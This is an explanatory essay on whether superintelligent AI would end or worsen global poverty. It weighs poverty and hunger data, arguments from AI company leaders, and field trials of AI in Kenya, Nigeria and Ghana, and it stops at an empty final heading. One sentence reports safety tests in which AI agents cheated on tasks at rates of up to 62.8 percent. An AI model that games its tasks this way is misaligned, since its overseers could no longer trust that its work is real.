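# Superintelligent AI and global poverty: the case that it would help the poor and the case that it would harm them

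## What poverty, hunger and superintelligence mean in this debate

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that a sufficiently capable system, or "superintelligence", would end poverty and hunger. Critics answer that solving these problems doesn't require superintelligence, and that governments and donors could end extreme poverty for less than companies now spend on AI. They add that the attempt could harm poor people, because the new wealth might never reach them, the systems might serve values they do not share, or a catastrophe might kill them along with everyone else. People in this debate often use the same words for different things. "Poverty" can mean consuming less than a fixed amount per day or lacking schooling and clean water, and "ending" it can mean a year of payments or a permanent change in how a country earns its income.

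### Extreme poverty

Extreme poverty means living below the World Bank's international poverty line, which has been $3.00 per person per day since June 2025. The line is set in 2021 dollars and adjusted for purchasing power. The Bank converts local currencies at rates that account for price differences between countries, so that $3.00 represents the same quantity of goods everywhere. In most poor countries, the surveys used to measure poverty record household consumption rather than income.

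The line is based on how the poorest countries define poverty. World Bank staff converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into common dollars and took the median, according to the Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). The median was $3.04 a day, Burkina Faso's line in 2022, and staff rounded it to $3.00. The first version, in 1990, was about $1 a day at 1985 prices. From 2022 to 2025 the line was $2.15 at 2017 prices, and many studies still use that figure.

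The change raised the Bank's count of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million without anyone becoming poorer. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), inflation alone would have raised the old line to $2.38, and roughly 540 million people lived below that level in 2024, compared with 817 million below $3.00. Most of the increase beyond inflation came about because several poor countries had raised their national poverty lines, largely after improving their household surveys. Studies that use $2.15 therefore give lower figures for the number of poor people and the money needed to help them than studies that use $3.00.

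Economists measure poverty with two main numbers. The headcount rate is the share of people below the poverty line, and the poverty gap is the total amount by which their consumption falls short of it. For example, if three households of four people each consume $2.00, $2.50 and $6.00 per person a day, eight of the twelve people are below the $3.00 line, so the headcount rate is two thirds. The first household is short by $4.00 a day (four people times $1.00) and the second by $2.00, so the poverty gap is $6.00 a day, or $2,190 a year.

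Now suppose a donor has $2.00 a day to give. Giving it to the second household halves the headcount rate. Giving it to the first leaves the rate unchanged, although that household needed the money most. The gap shrinks to $4.00 either way. The World Bank also uses the term "poverty gap" for an average. Its indicator for a higher line, *Poverty gap at $4.20 a day (2021 PPP) (%)*, gives the mean shortfall across the whole population as a percentage of the line, counting the shortfall of anyone who is not poor as zero. With the $3.00 line, the three households have a mean shortfall of $0.50, or about 17 percent of the line.

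The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity and Planet Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, about one in ten, live in extreme poverty in 2026. The UN's *No poverty* (2026), a chapter of its yearly report on the Sustainable Development Goals, gives 826 million. (Governments adopted the goals in 2015, and the first is to end poverty by 2030.) A data revision probably accounts for the difference. In March the World Bank (2026) put the 2026 rate at 10.0 percent. In September it lowered the rate to 9.8 percent (World Bank, 2026), mainly because a new survey had found less poverty in South Asia. Both figures for 2026 rest on forecasts of economic growth, since 2024 is the latest year with enough survey data.

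Extreme poverty has fallen enormously over the long run. *Past, Present, and Future* (Mahler, 2026) estimates that about 60 percent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, though the figures for the early decades are extrapolations with wide uncertainty. Much of the later decline happened in China and India. China went from a billion extremely poor people in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and India's progress began about a decade after China's, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*.

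Progress then stalled, and the global poverty rate is the same as in 2019. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000–13 had continued. The countries that reduced poverty quickly have little left, and most of the remaining poor live where economies grow slowly and populations grow quickly. Sub-Saharan Africa now has 71 percent of them, according to the UN. The World Bank projects that by 2030, 87 percent will live in sub-Saharan Africa or in fragile or conflict-affected states elsewhere.

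Forecasts of extreme poverty differ. The UN expects about 9 percent of people to be extremely poor in 2030, a slight improvement. The World Bank finds that at the growth rates of the past decade, both the poverty rate and the number of poor people would be higher in 2030 than now. Mahler estimates that if each country stayed on its current path, the rate would reach about 15 percent by 2050, adding more than 600 million poor people. If every country instead matched South Korea's historical pace, the World Bank estimates that the 2050 rate would be 1.2 percent. These projections extend past experience, so they leave out any large effect of AI, good or bad.

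Poverty can be measured by more than income. The UN Development Programme's index of acute poverty includes deprivations such as missed schooling and a lack of clean water or electricity. The index covers 1.2 billion people in its 2026 edition and has risen for the first time since its creation in 2010, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026).

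### Hunger and famine

Undernourishment, the UN's standard measure of hunger, means regularly getting too little food energy for a normal, active life. About 645 million people, or 7.8 percent of the world, were undernourished in 2025, according to WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026), which announced the newest edition of the UN's *State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World*. The chief economist of the UN's food agency gave a range of 608 to 696 million in the UN's *Press Conference by Máximo Torero* (2026). The fall since 2024 was only about 14 million, much less than the width of that range, so three consecutive annual falls are better evidence of a decline than the latest one alone.

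Hunger has thus eased while extreme poverty has stayed level, and the two are distributed somewhat differently across regions. Africa has 309 million undernourished people, a fifth of its population, and recently overtook Asia, which has 292 million. Yet the extreme poverty rate is below 5 percent in both East Asia and South Asia as the World Bank defines them (it groups Pakistan and Afghanistan with the Middle East). The UN agencies expect 510 to 520 million people to be undernourished in 2030, depending on how long the 2026 conflict in the Middle East keeps food prices up.

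Getting enough calories is also a low standard for a diet. A healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 per person per day in 2025, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, and 2.69 billion people could not afford it, according to the WHO release. Someone exactly at the extreme poverty line could spend all their money on food and still not be able to afford a healthy diet.

Famine is a much narrower term. The usual definition comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, a partnership of aid and UN organisations that grades food emergencies in five phases. An area is in famine, by the criteria of the IPC (2024), when three things hold together:

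- at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a town of 100,000 people, the last threshold means twenty deaths a day. A household can be starving, which the IPC calls "catastrophe", even if its area does not meet the criteria for famine. According to the Food Security Portal (2026), about 1.4 million people were in catastrophe in 2025, out of 266 million with acute food insecurity in 47 countries and territories.

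Most recent famines have occurred during wars. Analysts identified famine in Gaza Governorate and parts of Sudan in 2025, according to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026). WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reported that about 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in five, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse in May 2026. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026) reported that by October, admissions for severe malnutrition were rising sharply in several areas of Darfur already at risk of famine.

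### Superintelligence and related terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It need not be superintelligent, since a system no cleverer than a good engineer might transform an economy if it were cheap enough to run in millions of copies. Tool AI is AI that people deliberately keep limited in autonomy, generality or ability so that they stay in control of it, such as a program that only forecasts storms.

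Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend. The donor with $2.00 a day shows why this can be hard. A system told to cut the headcount rate as cheaply as possible would give the money to people just under the poverty line and nothing to the poorest. This would follow its instructions exactly but probably wouldn't be what anyone wanted. Alignment also raises the question of whose values count, since people disagree about what a good life or a fair distribution is.

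By December 2026 the leading AI models had produced mathematics that no person had managed. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished physics calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, but they sometimes cheat. In safety tests published in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the rate of cheating on tasks ranged from 0.8 percent for the best model to 62.8 percent for the worst. Superintelligence in the full sense has not arrived.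 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in November that it is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

Most of the world's people live far from the companies that build AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) assesses what AI means for the 5.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries.

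### Three senses of "solving" poverty

Governments or donors can lift everyone over the poverty line with cash transfers, which are payments made directly to households, with or without conditions. This costs $6.00 a day for the three households above, if the payer knows who is short and by how much. The headcount rate then stays at zero for as long as the payments last, even if nobody's own earnings change. The payer also needs a way to get the money to people. In 2023, for the first time, more than half the world's population had at least one social protection benefit, such as a pension or child allowance, but the UN counts 3.8 billion people with none.

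Growth raises people's own incomes until few of them are below the poverty line, as happened in China and South Korea, but it does not automatically reach everyone. Between 1990 and 2026, average consumption worldwide rose from $13 to $22 a day, while the average among extremely poor people rose from $1.80 to $1.95, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Part of that contrast arises because anyone who passes the $3.00 line leaves the group, so the group's average can never rise above it. Regional figures are stronger evidence that growth can miss the poorest. From 2019 to 2025, consumption among the poorest people barely grew in sub-Saharan Africa, and it fell in the region made up of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

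Growth has usually reached poor people through work. The World Bank points out that nearly all poor households own a single productive asset, their skills and capacity to work. It estimates that raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half. Jobs alone are not enough, since the UN counted 284 million workers in extreme poverty in 2025.

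A lasting end to poverty is a more demanding goal, because it has to survive bad years. Some 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and the World Bank describes most of them as "one shock away from falling back". One such shock, the COVID-19 pandemic, raised extreme poverty in sub-Saharan Africa by two percentage points, and the region took until 2025 to reverse the increase. War and bad government can keep poverty high for much longer. Mahler lists 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 percent by 2050, and 33 of them have armed conflict, fragile institutions, poor economic management or high corruption. This overlap does not prove which causes which, since poverty can also feed conflict, but it suggests that more money or better technology might not be enough in those countries.

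### Four claims that people run together

The statement that superintelligence will solve poverty usually contains more than one claim:

1. Superintelligence could end poverty.
2. It would end poverty.
3. Ending poverty requires it.
4. Its benefits are worth its risks.

The first claim is that a superintelligent AI could find the crops, medicines, production methods and policies that would make everyone well off. The second is a prediction about what companies, governments and the AI systems themselves would do with that ability. A person can accept the first and doubt the second, since the world already produces far more than it did in 1990, yet 811 million people are still extremely poor.

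The third claim is false if transfers, ordinary growth or tool AI could end poverty, though someone who believes they could might still want superintelligence because it could work faster. The fourth depends on the chance of a catastrophe, who would bear it and whether they had any say. A person can be sure that a well-aligned superintelligence would end poverty and still think that building one isn't worth the risk. It's also possible to want superintelligence for other reasons, such as new medicines, while thinking that poverty can be ended without it.

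The plausibility of each claim also depends on what "solving" means. The claim that superintelligence is necessary is hard to defend if the aim is to lift people over $3.00 a day with transfers, which governments already know how to make. It is easier to defend if the aim is to end poverty permanently in a country like Sudan, where decades of effort have not brought a lasting peace. But the first claim, that superintelligence could solve poverty, is then harder to defend, because it is far from obvious that greater intelligence could end a war whose parties want to fight it.

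## The argument that superintelligence would end poverty

The usual case for expecting superintelligence to end poverty has three premises:

1. Economic growth and new technology caused most past falls in poverty.
2. Superintelligence would greatly speed up both.
3. The gains would reach poor people.

If all three premises are true and the gains are large enough, superintelligence would end poverty. Without the third premise, it follows at most that superintelligence could end poverty. The best-known people who make the argument run AI companies, and some are much surer of the third premise than others.

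### Who makes the argument

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, states the conclusion most flatly. In November 2025 he told a forum in Washington that "AI and humanoid robots will actually eliminate poverty" and make everyone wealthy (Fortune, 2025). He gave no date, though he guessed that work would become optional in "10, 20 years or something like that" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*). He also said that charities had long tried to end poverty and had not succeeded, according to a translated account (GMT8 Press, *Musk and Huang Renxun dialogue on the same stage*, 2025). In May 2025 he had told an investment forum in Riyadh that robots would make the world economy "10 times the size" (The Circuit, *Musk sees Saudi future with robots and self-driving taxis*, 2025).

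Musk went further at the White House in September 2026. He predicted a "universal high income", meaning that machines would produce enough for everyone to live well, and said that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room had. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, lists some of the prerequisites: much more capable AI, cheap and reliable robots, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing power. Even then, it would be unclear who would buy robots for a village in Niger and who would own what they produced.

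In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so machines that do it would make housing, food and most other goods far cheaper. He also proposed taxing large companies and private land and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen of the United States. That plan would have paid nothing to most of the world's extremely poor people, nearly all of whom live in other countries. His later essays are more global but less specific. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he predicted shared prosperity on a scale hard to imagine today, and warned that AI could become mostly a tool for rich people if companies did not build enough computing capacity. In *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average but does not reliably make people more equal.

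The most detailed version of this argument is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, assumes that companies build "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what could happen in the five to ten years after that. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of new technology. He presents this as a goal and says it will not happen by default.

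Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less sure that AI can make economies grow, because people and institutions constrain an economy more than they constrain a laboratory. Even if things go well, he doesn't expect poorer countries to catch up fully in the first few years.

The growth target is also harder to reach than it sounds. Amodei writes that sub-Saharan Africa would match China's current output per person, roughly $13,000, in five to ten years. If the region's economy grew by 20 percent a year, it would be 6.2 times as large after ten years. With a constant population, output per person would rise from $2,000 to about $12,400. But the population grows by about 2.5 percent a year, so output per person would rise by only 17 percent a year and reach about $9,700. At that rate, the region would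 take about twelve years to match China's current level. (Figures adjusted for purchasing power would make the target somewhat easier to reach.) The delay hardly matters for extreme poverty, because at $9,700 per person few people would live on less than $3.00 a day unless the gains were extremely unequal.

Since then Amodei has worried more about how unequally the benefits might be shared. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated that growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible, this time without tying it to poor countries. He warned that Silicon Valley could become a separate economy that runs at a different speed and leaves the rest of the world behind. A month later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that growth would come very easily with powerful AI but distributing the benefits would not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei still predicted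 cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and "a world of abundance". But he now asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, which would lead to more deaths if it delayed cures.

People made the argument before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *Writing feedback requested*, a post from the early 2010s on the forum LessWrong, a student asked for comments on an essay about Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who works on how institutions could end poverty. The student wanted Pogge and other anti-poverty activists to work for a good "singularity", meaning a future in which AI safely improves itself beyond human abilities.

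One reader reduced the essay to three steps: we want to end poverty, an AI could end poverty, so we should build an AI. The reader pointed out that this wouldn't persuade Pogge, who probably thinks people can end poverty without AI, so the student would have to show that AI could do it sooner and safely enough. The student replied that the intended claim was stronger, that AI would end poverty permanently and have such wide effects that working on it was better than aid or institutional reform, even allowing for the uncertainty and the risk of bad consequences.

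The exchange then turned to a hypothetical bargain that Pogge was said to accept, in which people give nothing to charity for thirty years in return for a 50 percent chance of ending poverty forever. The value of the bargain depends heavily on the probability. If poverty would otherwise last another hundred years, a 50 percent chance of ending it after thirty removes 35 years of poverty on average, while a 1 percent chance removes less than one. The student had left the probability to other writers, and the reader objected that it was not Pogge's job to prove the chance was small. Another reader raised diminishing returns, arguing that if AI research already had more money than it could use well, the rest would do more good as ordinary aid.

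The first reader's objection also applies to Musk's comment about charities. Charities have not ended poverty, but the extreme poverty rate has fallen greatly since 1950 without humanoid robots.

### Growth and past falls in poverty

The first premise has good historical support. China's economy grew by more than 9 percent a year for 25 years from 1978, and income per person rose sevenfold, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Extreme poverty there had almost disappeared by 2015. Vietnam's growth rose from just under 6 percent a year in the 1980s to above 7 percent later, after its government opened up the economy. New technology helped the poor directly as well as through growth. Better fertilisers, pesticides and machines greatly increased crop yields in the twentieth century, which Amodei credits with saving millions of people from hunger.

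Faster growth would lift people out of extreme poverty much sooner. The average extremely poor person consumes $1.95 a day and would need 54 percent more to reach $3.00. Someone on $1.00 a day would have to triple their consumption. The table shows how long each would take at different steady growth rates. The middle row uses roughly China's growth rate per person after 1978, and the last uses the rate in Amodei's dream scenario, adjusted for population growth.

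| Growth per person per year | From $1.95 to $3.00 a day | From $1.00 to $3.00 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 22 years | 55 years |
| 8 percent | 6 years | 14 years |
| 17 percent | 3 years | 7 years |

These figures assume that poor people's consumption grows as fast as the economy. That was a fair assumption for much of East Asia, where growing industries needed large numbers of workers. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026) that it may not hold with advanced AI. He notes that industries such as textiles paid most of the new income to workers, so governments did not need to redistribute much. If machines did the work, their owners would get most of the income, and governments would have to redistribute it before most people benefited. The historical record is therefore good evidence that growth reduces poverty when it employs poor people, but much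 weaker evidence about growth that doesn't employ them.

### How superintelligence could speed up growth

The theoretical case for very fast growth rests on a feedback loop. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. At that rate it would double in under three years. Output per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but over the past 10,000 years the growth of the world economy has sped up greatly. On Davidson's account, more output used to support more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. The loop broke when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can use extra output to build more chips, which can run more AI workers. The theory does not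 predict who would receive the extra output.

Poor people could gain from cheaper goods even if their earnings stayed the same. If robots and AI halved the cost of producing and transporting everything a family buys, a family living on $2.00 a day could buy what now costs $4.00. But many of the poorest people are farmers, who sell some of the goods that would get cheaper. A family that sells maize for $2.00 and spends the money on other things gains nothing if every price halves, and it loses if only maize gets cheaper. Land might not get cheaper. The price argument is therefore strongest for people who buy most of their food and whose wages don't fall.

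AI could also make it worthwhile to do research that nobody now funds. According to Tadepalli, agricultural research is concentrated in the United States and deals mostly with American crops and growing conditions, because research on poor countries' crops usually costs too much to be worth doing. Suppose a better variety of cassava would earn its developer $10 million but cost $40 million to breed and test. No company would develop it, but one might if AI cut the cost to $5 million. The same reasoning applies to research on diseases that mainly affect people who can't pay much for medicine.

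Tadepalli, who once considered starting a company to do this kind of crop research, expects most of AI's long-term effect to come through products like these, including seeds, cures and new energy sources, but says that these predictions are "worth very little". A farmer could benefit from a new seed without knowing AI had helped to breed it, so trials in which farmers or nurses use an AI system directly would miss most of the benefit. The cassava example depends on how much of the cost AI can remove. AI could choose promising crosses very cheaply, but someone would still have to plant them in many different soils and wait for them to grow.

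In medicine, Amodei expects AI to speed up discovery. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. His evidence is that a few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, and that the discoveries often come later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that a lack of good ideas holds biology back. But hindsight probably makes some of these discoveries look easier than they were, and the tenfold figure is Amodei's guess.

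Governments could use AI to make better decisions. Amodei points out that East Asia's planners used a few powerful policies, such as promoting exports, rather than controlling whole economies. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. He also imagines an AI that helps each citizen claim everything the law entitles them to, which could be valuable where people don't receive the benefits they are owed. AI might also make cash transfers cheaper by helping governments find the households that need them.

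Automated production could let poor countries make things without first training many engineers and skilled workers. Tadepalli describes a model by Rafael Latham-Proenca in which machines come to contain most of the knowledge that production requires. A country could then catch up largely by acquiring machines, such as self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots. This would be faster than relying on education, which takes many years to raise output, because tractors can be shipped in weeks. The main obstacle is that the country would have to borrow abroad or raise money from its own citizens to pay for the machines. East Asian governments raised money at home by pushing people to save at very low interest rates, so that businesses could invest the savings. Tadepalli finds this the most promising growth strategy, but it would be hard to copy in countries where many families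 have almost nothing to save.

### Physical and biological limits

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for crops to grow. If a new variety of maize needs eight generations of breeding and the climate allows two a year, developing it takes four years. Amodei accepts this kind of limit and rejects the idea that AI would transform the world in days. He compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are of little use without enough planes. Growing cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals can take months, and experiments on people often take years.

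Regulation adds more time. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He warns that a flood of new drugs would overload regulators unless governments reformed the process, for example by accepting computer simulations in place of some experiments.

Amodei answers that researchers can run many experiments at once and that very effective drugs need smaller trials. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved within nine months. He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one. Running experiments at once doesn't help when each depends on the result of the last, as Amodei acknowledges. The COVID-19 vaccines also had unusual advantages, because rich governments spent heavily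 on them and so many people were catching the disease that trials produced results quickly. Few diseases of poor countries attract that much money.

These limits affect when poverty would end more than whether it would. If superintelligence took 25 years to produce the crops and vaccines that Amodei expects in ten, the argument would still hold, though many more people would spend their lives in poverty first.

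### Inventing something and delivering it

Many poor people still lack the benefits of technologies invented long ago. Scientists developed the first polio vaccine in the 1950s, but the disease still exists. Engineers built the first public power stations in the 1880s, but lack of electricity is still common enough for the UN to use it as a sign of poverty. So the benefits of superintelligence to poor people would depend heavily on the adoption lag, the number of years between the most advanced economies putting a technology to productive use and a poorer economy doing the same.

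Researchers can shorten this delay by inventing things that are easy to deliver. Malaria patients need treatment each time they catch the disease. An effective one-dose vaccine would need only one visit, and changing mosquitoes so that they couldn't carry malaria would need none. Mobile phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary sales. Weak government doesn't always prevent delivery either. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, after a worldwide vaccination campaign. These examples support Amodei, and also Tadepalli, who notes that technologies from rich countries tend to spread around the world.

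But many people in sub-Saharan Africa own a phone and still live on less than $3.00 a day. A product that people can buy cheaply, or that works without any effort from them, can improve their health or save them time. Earning much more usually also requires roads, credit, customers and safety from theft and violence. The argument is therefore stronger for disease than for income, and Amodei is also more confident about health.

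Some people may also refuse what AI offers. Amodei calls this the "opt-out problem" and compares it to opposition to vaccines. He worries that the people who most need better technology could reject it, and he doesn't think it is right to force them. But he argues that people usually adopt health and consumer technologies eventually when the choice is individual, whereas collective political decisions have held back technologies such as nuclear power.

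Amodei has become less confident that markets would bring the benefits of AI to poor countries. He told Patel in 2026 that markets work well enough to get new drugs to people in rich countries, but he worried about people in the developing world being left behind. Getting medicine to them "won't happen on its own", he said, so Anthropic was working with philanthropists. Patel then asked how poor countries would grow. Catch-up growth has depended on bringing capital and know-how to places with underused labour, and that would no longer work if labour stopped being the scarce resource. Amodei answered that growth from within was better than philanthropy, and suggested building data centres and AI-based drug companies in Africa. But a data centre employs few people once it is running, so it would reduce poverty mainly through taxes, cheap computing or local businesses that used it.

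### Corruption, weak institutions and war

A government can waste, steal or fail to use the gains from technology. Amodei describes a vicious cycle in which corruption worsens poverty and poverty breeds more corruption, and he says that any AI-driven development plan has to deal with it. His dream scenario is especially vulnerable to this because half the growth would come from better economic decisions. But he also writes that governments will not, and should not, hand over economic policy to an AI. The AI would therefore have to be an adviser, which politicians could ignore.

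East Asia is a weaker precedent than it first seems. *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, describes a 1993 World Bank book on Japan and seven other fast-growing economies in the region. These economies grew by 5 percent a year from 1965 to 1990. This is probably growth per person, but even so it suggests that the 10 percent Amodei cites was exceptional. The Bank's staff credited sound economic management, investment in people and a push for exports. They warned other developing countries without strong institutions against industrial policy, in which a government promotes chosen industries. The working paper questions whether this warning was too cautious. If the warning was right, some of the policies that Amodei wants AI to improve would work worst in the countries that need growth most.

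Amodei's main reply is that countries have escaped poverty before and that intelligence improved the decisions involved, so AI could make such decisions better than people do. Corruption doesn't rule out growth either, since China grew quickly for decades despite a good deal of it. Some uses of AI could also get around officials. If an AI told people exactly what they were owed, a clerk would find it harder to keep part of a payment.

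The strength of this reply depends on why governments choose bad policies. If ministers want growth but don't know how to get it, better advice could help a great deal. If they stay in power by giving contracts to supporters, they may already know which policies would help the poor and have reasons to avoid them. An official who takes a share of welfare payments is unlikely to install software that would expose the theft. Both situations exist, often in the same country, so AI advice would probably raise growth in some poor countries and change little in others.

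War is a bigger problem for the argument. Amodei thinks AI will tend to reduce poverty, but he sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour peace or democracy in the same way, because it can help both sides in a conflict. He also expects it to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, which would help dictators. This is hard to reconcile with his optimism about poverty, since conflict and weak government are common in the countries where Mahler expects extreme poverty to last.

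Malawi and Zambia are very poor but mostly peaceful, and cheap machines, better seeds and new vaccines could plausibly achieve much of what Amodei hopes for there. But better seeds would not help farmers in Sudan who have fled the fighting and have no land to plant.

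## What today's AI has done for poor people

Researchers have tested today's AI in shops, schools, clinics and farms in poorer countries. Several trials found benefits, but the World Bank writes in its 2026 World Development Report that it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI is speeding up economic growth, creating more and better jobs or improving public services at scale.

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI and compare them with the rest. Researchers often give the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary within a group. An improvement of 0.2 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a class to ahead of about 58 percent of it.

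### Business advice in Kenya

In 2023 researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, including people who sold food, farmed or washed cars. For about six months, half could ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, while the others had only a standard business guide. Four in five owners had never used generative AI before the study, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

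*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that the AI assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant than without it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15 percent. If each group made up half the sample, the average gain would be about 2.5 percent, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

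The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed. Suppose the assistant tells two shopkeepers to cut prices and advertise more. A busy shop might attract enough new customers to cover the cost, but a struggling one could lose what little profit it had. The World Bank explains the gap by saying that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business. It also says that stronger owners got more tailored advice from the assistant, but this seems to conflict with the trial's finding that the advice itself did not explain the gap.

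The result counts against the hope that AI will make up for a lack of expertise, since the owners who most needed help lost money by taking it. But it comes from only one trial, and results for subgroups are less certain than results for the whole sample. The evidence that the two groups fared differently is stronger than the evidence that the better businesses gained.

### Tutoring in Nigeria and Ghana

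AI has done better in schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4, as an English tutor for first-year senior secondary students in Nigeria. Teachers guided the after-school sessions for six weeks. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 59 percent of the comparison group. Scores on the whole test rose by 0.31, but the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which students would probably pick up just by using Copilot.

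The comparison students had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of spending more time on English with a teacher nearby. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of sessions and let only one group use the AI. But a head teacher deciding whether to run the programme may not care which part worked, as long as the programme as a whole is worth the money.

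In Ghana, an AI maths tutor called Rori sends lessons by text message to basic phones. In a randomised trial, students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, according to the World Bank. Rori cost about $5 per student to run. It combines AI with lessons that people wrote in advance, so good lessons and regular practice may account for much of the benefit.

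Neither trial followed children into work. Better English or maths could raise their earnings years later, but only if they can find jobs that use those skills. The World Bank reports early signs that some students let AI do thinking they would otherwise do themselves. Six weeks is too short to tell whether that would eventually cancel out the gains.

Teachers in Sierra Leone increasingly use an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of searching the web, because it is cheaper and gives more useful advice on adapting lessons to their pupils. This is good evidence that teachers like the assistant, but not that their pupils learn more.

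### Health care

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, first tried software with fixed rules, which reminded staff what to do about common conditions but struggled with the variety of cases they saw. Penda then adopted AI Consult, which uses a large language model to check clinicians' decisions during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some to clinicians with AI Consult and some to clinicians without it. Independent doctors who reviewed visits found that clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

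The share of patients who said they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. That isn't surprising, because most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a stomach upset recover whatever the clinician does. A study would need far more patients, or much sicker ones, to detect a change in serious illness or deaths. Penda also had years of experience with digital records and redesigned the system so that staff would not ignore its warnings. A rural clinic with paper records and frequent power cuts could not easily do the same.

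Kenyan mothers can send questions to PROMPTS, a text-message service that answers in Swahili using an open AI model. More than three million people have enrolled. In a randomised trial at 40 health facilities, women who used the service learned more about pregnancy and childcare and sought care more often, according to the World Bank. The trial tested the whole service, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI.

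Other studies measure how well a tool performs a task instead of what happens to patients. In Bangladesh, AI helped clinics screen nearly 40 percent more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. An Indian phone app that listens to coughs correctly flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis. But the app's usefulness also depends on how many healthy people it flags. Suppose ten people in 1,000 have the disease and the app wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. It would send nine sick people and 198 healthy ones for further tests, which a small clinic might not have the staff or money to do.

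AI tools can also fail in new places. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the pictures that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted. For a family that pays for its own health care, unnecessary tests could use up the money for treatment.

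Rigorous evidence on AI in health care is scarce. The World Bank counted 9,762 studies of digital health tools that use AI. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a poor setting, and 17 of those could show that the AI caused a change in health, quality of care or efficiency.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

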